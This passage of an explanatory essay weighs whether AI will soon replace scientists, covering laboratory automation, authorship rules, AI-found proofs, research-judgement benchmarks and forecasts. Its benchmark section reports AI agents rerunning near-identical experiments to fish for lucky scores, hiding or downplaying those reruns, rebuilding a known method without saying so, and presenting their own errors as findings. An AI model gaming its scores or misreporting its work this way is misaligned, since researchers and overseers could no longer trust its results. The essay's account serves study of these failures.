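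The ceiling of 1.67 also assumes that the laboratory work stays the same, but a good desk tool can reduce that work. At OpenAI's hit rate, a laboratory has to build about nine proteins to get one that binds, compared with about four at the rate of Anthropic's August designs. An agent that chose experiments well could save the biologist weeks at the bench, but this depends on its research judgement rather than its speed.

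Slow laboratory work protects scientists from replacement less than the formula seems to suggest, because the formula measures how long the work takes, not who does it. If an agent did all the desk work and technicians followed its protocols, the leukaemia project would still take at least 60 days, but it might not need a scientist. Codreanu expects that in the short and medium term people will have to validate what models produce, since clinical testing, replication and expert judgement are central to science. Of these, only expert judgement clearly requires a scientist, and only for as long as models lack it.

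### Automating the laboratory

Robots would reduce the total time more than another improvement in desk tools would. If they made all the laboratory work twice as fast, they would save 30 days, nearly as many as the tenfold speedup of desk work.

But laboratory work includes waiting, and a robot cannot make cells grow faster. Suppose that 20 of the 60 days are spent on tasks such as pipetting and preparing samples, and 40 on waiting for cells to grow. A robot that handles samples five times faster would cut the 20 days to 4, but the cells would still need 40 days to grow.

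| Change to the project | Desk days | Laboratory days | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 60 | 100 | 1 |
| Desk work 10 times faster | 4 | 60 | 64 | 1.56 |
| Desk work 10 times faster, all laboratory work 2 times faster | 4 | 30 | 34 | 2.94 |
| Desk work 10 times faster, handling 5 times faster, waiting unchanged | 4 | 44 | 48 | 2.08 |

These figures are for a single project. A robot can work at night and tend fifty dishes of growing cells at once, so a laboratory's yearly output could rise much more than the speed of any one project. This would help with a backlog of untested hypotheses, because the waiting periods in most of the experiments can overlap.

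ChemAgents is a current agent system that runs experiments. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, it physically carried out six multistep chemical tasks, in each of which it made a substance and measured its properties. It completed a seventh task, on reactions driven by light, in a new laboratory. But people had prescribed the tasks, and the work did not include independent confirmation of the products. So the system can follow a plan in the laboratory, but it is less clear that a chemist could rely on the result without repeating some of the measurements.

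Automation is also furthest along in chemistry. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that the experiments that can be automated are still fairly limited, "mostly some chemistry experiments". Work with animals is much harder to automate. Robots that handle real materials raise safety problems that software does not, and automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Even without its own robots, Anthropic's protein campaign used 12,500 hours of computing on high-end chips, and Horsman guesses that the laboratory tests cost over $100,000 on top of that. A biologist with one small grant could more easily afford an agent that suggests a leukaemia drug than a machine that tests it.

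## AI as co-author of discoveries

Chernyshenko called "AI as a co-author of scientific discoveries" the main trend of 2026, but Kashevarova's report on Vesti includes no example or explanation from him. In Russian, the "author" of a discovery can mean its discoverer, so he probably meant that AI contributes ideas, not that it is named on papers. But a scientist's co-author normally also puts her name on the paper and answers for the result if someone finds a mistake in it.

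AI can separate these parts of authorship. In June 2026 the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant ran an article about the mathematician Timothy Gowers and his experiments with AI. Alexander Poddiakov, a psychologist, signed the article but told readers that the chatbot DeepSeek had written most of the text. He had asked it for a summary because he was not a mathematician and might have garbled the details himself. By his own account, then, he was badly placed to check what DeepSeek wrote.

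### Why journals do not accept AI as an author

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires every author to contribute substantially to the work, help draft or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the work. In May 2023 the committee added that journals should not list chatbots as authors, because chatbots cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. People who use chatbots must disclose it.

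The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors and publishers, had taken the same position in February 2023, partly because a model is not a legal entity and so cannot declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement. *Nature* ruled out AI authors in January 2023, after a few papers had listed ChatGPT as one. *Science* at first banned AI-written text and later allowed it with disclosure, but it kept the ban on AI authors.

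None of these reasons depends on how good the model is. A model that finds a brilliant proof still cannot sign a licence or face an investigation, so better models alone would not give journals a reason to change the rule.

Journals list scientists who died before publication as authors, but those scientists were responsible for their work while they did it. Some physics papers have thousands of authors, few of whom could defend every part, but each part has someone who can explain it. If a model produces a step that no human author understands, there may be nobody who can explain it. At least one conference, Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, nevertheless required an AI system as first author, as an experiment.

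Computer scientists have no single rule like the medical editors', but several papers from November 2026 follow the same practice: people are the authors, and a note at the end describes what the models did. The note in *Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026) lists the models' contributions by section. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 helped to draft one section and GPT-6 Astra helped to refine an algorithm. In *Improved (Minimum) Spanning Tree Construction in the HYBRID Model* (2026), four models helped only with the writing. Both notes state that the human authors checked the AI-assisted content and take full responsibility.

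Such notes can be vague about who had the ideas. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) discloses that its authors developed the ideas behind two theorems "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra". That could mean that the model criticised their ideas or that it came up with most of the ideas itself.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. His hypothesis became the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

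*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge directed the work toward combining two ideas from a much simpler version of the problem, then guided it to the right analogous situation, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For example, the argument links many copies of a construction called a theta lift into a chain, and Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a sum up to one million would need a chain of 1,000. Alpöge thought this line alone would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

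An earlier attempt suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered. Anthropic had described how Claude, asked to resolve the hypothesis, failed but produced a weaker result about the zeros. Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and had 60 copies of itself vet its approaches, while the people involved did little more than tell it to "keep going", as Scientific American reported. The mathematician James Maynard told the magazine that none of these approaches could lead to the hypothesis itself. The earlier attempt is only weak evidence about Alpöge's contribution, because other things also changed between the two attempts. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline begins with a determinant argument that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so he and Claude could build on an idea that had not been public before.

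"Co-author" seems about right as a description of Claude's contribution to the ideas over the whole project, though it may understate Claude's part in the last stage. It overstates Claude's responsibility, because Alpöge released the proof and took on the job of explaining it, including parts he had not yet mastered. Mathematicians have credited the proof differently. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the software that checked it, congratulated Alpöge and did not mention Claude, while Rubinstein (2026) put both names in his title, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

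### How Lean checked the proof

Alpöge could release a proof that he did not fully understand because it was in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier theorems.

One example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. If the numbers are 2k and 2m, their sum is 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), which is even. The kernel accepts this step because it matches a law of arithmetic already in Lean's library. If someone wrote 2(k − m) by mistake, the kernel would reject the proof.

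But the kernel cannot check whether a theorem means what people think it means. If someone defined "even" to include every whole number, Lean would accept a proof that 3 is even. So mathematicians check the statement of a theorem as well as its proof.

Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks of Alpöge's proof. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one.

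Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker checked the complete proof in less than half an hour. He and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code. The verdicts come from the checking programs, which anyone can rerun without Claude, so using a Claude product to check Claude's proof is not circular.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. The original proof is 17 million lines long, and KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), an article on a German AI site, reports that nobody had yet understood it two days after its release. By then Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI tools. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis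 to 13 simpler-looking hypotheses but does not yet prove any of them outright. A 76,000-line Lean proof followed on 25 November and should be easier to understand, though it is still very long.

### The spanning-tree algorithm

Suppose a company wants to connect 1,000 villages by cable and knows what each possible link would cost. The cheapest set of links that connects them all is called a minimum spanning tree. Computer scientists had long wanted an algorithm that makes no random choices and always finds this tree in linear time, which means that doubling the number of links only doubles the work. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such an algorithm.

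The practical gain is small because the best earlier algorithm of this kind was already extremely close to linear, but the problem had been open for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it. He quotes the three authors as writing that AI "entirely generated" the main ideas, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, then carefully verified the work before simplifying and clarifying it.

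"Co-author" understates the model's contribution here. If a doctoral student had come up with the same ideas and three professors had checked and tidied her proof, most people would call it her result. The order of names would not have shown this, because theoretical computer scientists usually list authors alphabetically. Citations will not show it either. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related problem, already cites the new algorithm under the names of Khanna, Putterman and Song.

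Still, the three did more than sign the paper. A reader who doubts a step can ask someone who has worked through it. Simplifying a proof is also real mathematical work, and it often determines whether other people can build on the result. By these standards, the three kept an important part of a scientist's role, though not the part theorists usually admire one another for.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

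On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

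Lean catches sign errors, such as a plus in place of a minus. But according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), only about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a computer could check, and roughly 400 did not. The three withdrawals are weak evidence of how many of those 400 are wrong, because hardly anyone had had time to read them.

One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Moshkovitz had worked towards for many years. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even a slightly better approximate answer than current methods give would be very hard to compute. On his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson quotes what she texted him after looking at the paper. She found it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", with many irrelevant citations. When she wanted clear versions of two central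 claims, she asked Astra, whereas normally she could have written to the author. Astra pieced the claims together from all over the paper.

Of these cases, the manuscripts come closest to replacement. For most of them, no person seems to have done the work that a mathematician does between receiving a problem and writing up its solution. "Co-author" therefore understates the model's contribution, because it hardly had a human author to work with. People chose the problems, wrote the prompts and decided to publish, on the recommendation of an advisory group that included Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI also took responsibility for the results, at least in that it withdrew the faulty ones.

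But OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs without explaining each one. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that people had understood almost none of them. Mathematicians outside OpenAI had to start working through them on their own, so although the release did some of their work by supplying proofs, it also gave them many more to understand.

### Why mathematics is a special case

A reader can believe a machine-checked proof whether or not its author is honest, careful or human, because the computer checks every step. Aaronson remarks that a Lean proof gives much more certainty than journals normally demand. In mathematics, then, people can safely use a result before anyone can answer for its details.

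Most sciences have nothing like this. In the leukaemia project, a program could recheck the calculations, but it couldn't confirm that the dish held the right cells or that someone added the right drug. Readers have to trust whoever did the experiment, or repeat it. The cases from mathematics therefore make AI look more independent than it would be in a biology laboratory.

Even in mathematics, Lean checks only whether a theorem is true, not whether the idea was new or whose it was, and these questions are getting harder. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of the same famous conjecture about how hard certain algebraic expressions are to compute. Aaronson thought their techniques looked similar. Harrison Dupré (2026) mentions, in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, that an argument over credit broke out after OpenAI announced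 in September a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Williams writes that critics accused the company of bullying Alpöge and his colleague Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on a rival proof. A rule about listing models as authors would not have settled that quarrel, because it was between people.

### Sergeev's equal partner

In June 2026, the physicist Alexander Sergeev, a former president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, made a bolder claim than Chernyshenko. He told TASS at the St Petersburg economic forum that AI had for the first time become an equal partner of the scientist and was no longer merely a tool, because it provides new knowledge that scientists admit they did not have before. According to the online newspaper *Vek*, Sergeev also said in the interview that AI does not produce the result by itself, but that a professional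 steers it and the two "brainstorm" together. The technology site Ferra summarises him in much the same way.

Sergeev was right about new knowledge, and the autumn's proofs are better evidence for it than anything available when he spoke. "Equal" is harder to defend, because partners in a research project share the blame when it goes wrong, and either can refuse to sign. If the spanning-tree algorithm had turned out to be faulty, Khanna, Putterman and Song would have had to withdraw it and would have been embarrassed, while GPT-6.2 Astra would have lost nothing. Sergeev himself pointed out that tens of millions of scientists enrich AI with their knowledge and pay to do so, which sounds more like the relationship between a company and its customers than a partnership of equals.

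In another respect, he gives AI too little credit. He said that people set the direction, but the spanning-tree paper reports minimal intellectual intervention, and telling Claude to "keep going" is hardly setting a direction. People still chose the problem in both cases, and whether AI can also choose good problems is a separate question. But between choosing the problem and checking the answer, the model seems to have found much of the direction on its own.

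### How theoretical computer science has reacted

Theoretical computer scientists publish many of their best results at conferences, and one of the most prestigious is the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC). *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) sets out the experimental rules that its programme committee adopted for 2027. The committee is concerned that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

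The two previous editions each drew about 800 submissions. The public list for 2027, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 in November 2026. The number roughly doubled despite the limit, and might have grown even more without it. Watching every video once would take about 278 hours if each lasted ten minutes.

The rules allow an author to submit a proof that a model found, as long as a person can explain it. This is a sensible standard when nobody can reliably tell whose idea a proof was. It also makes it harder to submit many proofs without reading them. But a video explanation is a weak test, because an author can rehearse one that a model wrote. Live questions would be better, but they would take far more of the reviewers' time.

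Hiring committees have a similar problem, because a long list of papers no longer shows that a candidate can do research. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that a group of theory faculty is urging committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

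Under this proposal, a candidate with twenty recent papers would have little advantage over one with three good ones, so researchers would have less reason to produce papers in bulk. But earlier papers would count without limit, which favours people who started before the models became so strong. A student who began her doctorate in 2026 could show only three papers and would depend much more on how well she could explain them.

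## Whether AI can judge what is worth researching

In the cases from mathematics, people had already decided which problems were worth solving. That decision is part of a scientist's job, so AI could replace scientists only if it had research judgement, which is the ability to choose questions, pick promising experiments and tell which findings matter. AI researchers usually call this "research taste".

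The biologist with the leukaemia drug uses all of these abilities. She chooses a question when she decides that this drug, rather than another, is worth a year of her time. She chooses an experiment when she decides to test the drug on healthy cells before raising the dose. If 15% fewer leukaemia cells survive in the treated dish, she has to assess whether the difference is due to chance and, if it is real, whether it is large enough to help a patient. Someone could be excellent at planning experiments and still spend years on a question that nobody cares about.

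In 2026, several groups tested AI models on some of the skills needed to judge what is worth researching. Almost all the tests concern AI research itself, where experiments are programs and results come quickly.

### Choosing the next experiment

Models have done best at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model or expert described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent wrote the program, ran it and reported the result. Everyone had the same coding agent, so programming skill should hardly affect the scores. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours.

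The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and they were paid to read up on the field first. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much chip time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

M = C(expert) / C(model)

M is the expert's time divided by the model's time to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

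The 95% confidence interval for the 2.3 figure is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there are few tasks (seven for Opus 5.5, which refused one) and the results differ enormously between them. The figure is a geometric mean, so Opus 5.5 could still have been less efficient than the expert on some tasks. For example, a model that was ten times as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another would score √(10 × 0.5), or about 2.2.

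TasteVal spread 24 experts over eight tasks, so its human baseline is typically the best of about three people. They were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, though many scientists now would. An institute deciding whether it still needs a scientist should compare the model alone with a scientist using the same model, but TasteVal does not include that comparison.

The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

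Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. None contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. With one chip and 40 hours, recombining known methods is probably the sensible choice. The AI company Prime Intellect saw something similar when it had agents compete to train a small language model in fewer steps. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but even the winning methods resembled published ones.

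### Carrying a question through to a result

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, set a harder test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to devise a new way to train a model further after its initial training. It compared their work with a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

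GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. The figure would be 35% without a correction for how much Sol's method slowed training. Owen's full report of the same title (2026) puts Fable 5's gain at 2%.

Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which let lucky variation make their methods look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its reruns at all. A laboratory that used these agents would have to check everything they reported.

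Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, already knew the human method from their training data, but neither matched its performance, so a lack of ideas cannot be the whole problem. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several bad results. The method works, so Fable 5.1 may have mistaken a fault in its own version for a fault in the method.

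The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, though, because Epoch chose a human method that had succeeded. Many human teams with the same chips would presumably also have found nothing, but researchers rarely publish such failures.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided this problem by asking whether an agent's work was good enough to publish. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on model use. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble a model's training data. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would for a leading conference.

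The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But their papers scored only 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The authors found the agents' opening ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents gave up on good ideas too quickly. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches on small or artificial data, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the reasoning "a huge leap".

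The agents also had a reviewer, another agent that saw only the finished paper. It never accepted a draft, and it pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and both left more than half of their model budget unused.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that their well-known position in the debate about self-improving AI could have influenced the study. However, the team repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and most of the failures recurred.

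Agents have done much better when the goal was measurable. Kirgis and colleagues cite several examples, including a 2026 study by Wen and colleagues in which agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. A program scored each attempt by how well the trained model performed, and the agents beat human experts in a limited comparison. But people had already decided what the agents should improve and how to measure it.

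### Choosing between proposals

The closest thing to a test of whether AI can choose research questions is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark of research proposals on AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For each of 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, a model has to identify the one the researchers preferred.

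The best model, Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would manage 77%, and guessing would give 50%. Fable 5 got about 55 of the 92 pairs right, while guessing would get about 46. The margin of error is roughly ten percentage points, so even Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from luck. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance.

Fable 5 reached 60% only at its highest reasoning setting. At a low setting it got 48%, so longer reasoning seems to help, though the difference is only about 11 pairs and may be partly luck.

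Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions, getting 69% right. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it, though a proposal that answers its question well may still not be worth a year's work.

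The correct answers in this benchmark are human opinions and don't depend on how the research turned out. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A model that disagrees with them could in principle be right. TasteVal is fairer in this respect because a strange choice that works earns a good score.

Models can also propose research. *rTaste* (2026) asked them for small experiments inspired by a recent paper. Most of the experiments were sound, but they usually tested the paper's own claims or extended it in an obvious way, and few opened a new direction. Much of what human researchers propose is obvious too, so it is hard to judge how bad this result is without giving them the same exercise.

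Anthropic's own account sounds very different. The company said in June that humans make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research, The Decoder reported. But choosing what to try after a failed run could count as a directional decision, and a project may involve hundreds of such choices. If people make only five in a hundred decisions, those could still include which project to start and when to stop it.

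### Recognising what a result means

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including research design and short research reports. Six models received about as much background as a new employee would, with one attempt at each task and no human help.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then reported the result of its own error as a key finding about the models' abilities.

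Epoch graded six recent models again in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

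The models in TasteVal chose experiments efficiently, but they were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, so it could build its next experiment on an improvement that was only noise.

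### Why the results differ

Some of these tests used newer models than others, but that explains only part of the difference, because results also varied for the same model. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 in TasteVal, which is statistically indistinguishable from the expert baseline, but the experts in another test rejected its papers.

| Test | Could the model measure its progress? | Comparison | Result |
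|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Yes, usually within ten minutes | Best expert attempt on each task | Best model 2.3 times as efficient |
| Wen and colleagues | Yes | Human experts, in a limited comparison | Agents did better |
| Owen and Bye | Yes, but the score was noisy | One successful human method | 15% and 2% of its gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Only through AI reviews | Standard of a leading conference | 2 and 1 out of 6 |
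| Baig and colleagues | No | Other researchers, at 77% | Best model 60% |

A quick, reliable score makes research easier because an agent can try something, measure it and keep whatever works. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by hiding the score on four of their tasks. The efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison could still see the score. The evidence is weak, but both drops are in the direction one would expect.

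A target score can also lead an agent to cheat. Owen and Bye's agents had a score to beat and looked for runs that beat it by chance. Kirgis and colleagues' agents reported their negative results honestly when they had no target score.

The comparisons also differ in how much time the people had. The experts in TasteVal had the same few days as the models, whereas the authors who rejected the agents' papers had spent months on their own papers. Experts with only six days might also have produced unpublishable work.

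In all five tests, people set the question or the topic. When an agent chooses its own question, a weak paper may be due to a poor idea, poor execution or both, as *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out. Supplying the question isolates the execution, but it leaves out a large part of research judgement. A simple prompt can also conceal the expertise people used to choose the problem and check the solution, according to *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). For example, anyone can tell a model to try the Riemann hypothesis, but only because mathematicians established long ago that it was worth proving.

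Finally, a model can seem to have good judgement because it has read the answer, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret and Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished papers. Epoch's test lost much of its value as a test of invention once newer models had learned the method. People also rely on what they have read, but a scientist's judgement matters most when nobody has published the answer. A test that allows recall will therefore make models look closer to replacing scientists than they are.

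### From AI research to biology and physics

Jaffe and Sherburn warn that their tasks may not represent even the AI research that leading companies do, which uses far more computing power and rarely has such a clear score. Biology differs from their tasks even more. A model in TasteVal could learn from many successive experiments within 40 hours of chip time. The leukaemia project has 60 days in the laboratory, most of them spent waiting for cells to grow, so the biologist may get only three or four rounds of experiments. An agent that does well by learning from many quick attempts would lose much of its advantage there.

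It would keep more of that advantage if it could predict results without running the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models have closed about half the gap between simply guessing that the last score will repeat and making the best prediction that random variation allows. This ability would be very useful in a laboratory where experiments are slow, but biology has more sources of variation than a training run, and much of what affects an experiment is never written down.

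The models' weaknesses are probably more likely than their strengths to carry over to laboratory work. Cells vary from dish to dish, so experiments need repeating, and a model that rarely repeats a quick computer experiment is unlikely to repeat one that takes a month. A laboratory could make repeats compulsory, but someone would still have to decide which surprising results need more than the required minimum.

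Some questions in biology can be scored fairly quickly, such as whether a designed protein binds to its target. Whether the protein would make a useful medicine is more open-ended and can take years to answer. In physics, too, an astrophysicist with public survey data can test an analysis in minutes, so TasteVal is fairly relevant to her work. It is much less relevant to a committee choosing the next particle collider, because the committee cannot build several and keep the best.

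Tests outside AI research that rule out recall seem to be rare. Kirgis and colleagues mention a similar study in the natural sciences, but its target papers were already public. The British research funder ARIA built Albert, an agent that explores simple virtual worlds whose laws differ from ours. Albert has to choose hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results, and textbook knowledge doesn't help. But the people who built each world wrote its laws, so there is always something to find. A biologist, by contrast, doesn't know in advance whether she can answer her question, and she has to decide when to stop looking.

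## What "soon" could mean

Chernyshenko's forecast depends on when models start to repeat their experiments and stick with good ideas. The next generation may do both, or models may still fail at both in ten years. Nobody can test the forecast without a date for "soon" and a definition of "replace" based on an event that outsiders can observe.

### Three versions that could be checked

None of the following versions comes from Chernyshenko. Each describes an event that would count against him if it happened by the date.

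*By the end of 2028, an AI system takes a biology question from proposal to replicated result with no scientist involved.* This version is about the scientist's role, so technicians could handle the cells as long as they only followed the system's protocols, and people could set the budget and veto dangerous experiments. A separate laboratory would have to repeat the result. The developers would have to register every attempt before it began, so that a company couldn't run 500 projects and publish only the one that worked.

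To meet the deadline, an agent would have to start the leukaemia project by the end of August 2028 and get everything right the first time. Even if agents finish the desk work in 4 days, the laboratory work takes about 60, and repeating it takes another 60. One success would show only that AI can fill the role once. A stricter test could require agents to succeed as often as human groups do with similar questions.

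*By the end of 2027, a leading AI company runs its research on new models for three months without any person choosing experiments or interpreting results.* Only the company could see this happening, so an outside auditor would have to confirm it. AI researchers are scientists, so the event would contradict the forecast read literally. But a minister responsible for universities probably had a much broader group of scientists in mind.

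*By the end of 2030, at least one country employs a quarter fewer researchers than in 2025, although its research spending has kept up with inflation.* This version is about jobs, and it is the easiest to check because governments already count researchers. The condition on spending rules out ordinary budget cuts, but the drop would not prove that AI was the cause, because the money might have gone into buildings.

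### The forecasts for 2027 and 2028

The forecasts hardest to reconcile with Chernyshenko's come from the AI Futures Project, the group known for its scenario "AI 2027". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows AI development. By this they mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

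A superhuman AI researcher in this sense would not necessarily replace anyone, because the definition compares AI alone with people alone, and a company might do best with both. The forecast about virtually all tasks conflicts more directly with Chernyshenko's claim, since those tasks include a scientist's desk work. But someone who gave that outcome a 35% chance could still call it unlikely.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current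 acceleration to AI, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast.

Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Either AI research changed dramatically or the estimate is too high, and outsiders can't easily tell which. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

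Lifland and colleagues used several methods to get from this evidence to a date.

| What they project forward | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| The levels of automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| The research speed-up per point on an index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
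| Their full model, limited to runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The closeness of the dates is less reassuring than it seems, because much of the data comes from one company. The February date also typically depends on the assumption that AI already had the research judgement of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the agents' rejected papers and their poor results at choosing between proposals.

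It is also disputed how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works at METR but did not work on the report. She points out that models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power, so software would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, then

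A = √(L × C)

where A is the speed-up in software progress, L is the speed-up in researchers' work, and C is experimental computing power relative to its earlier trend. With C at 1, a software speed-up of 2.5 would require researchers to work 6.25 times as fast. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9, and about 10 once she allows for easy ideas running out. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12.

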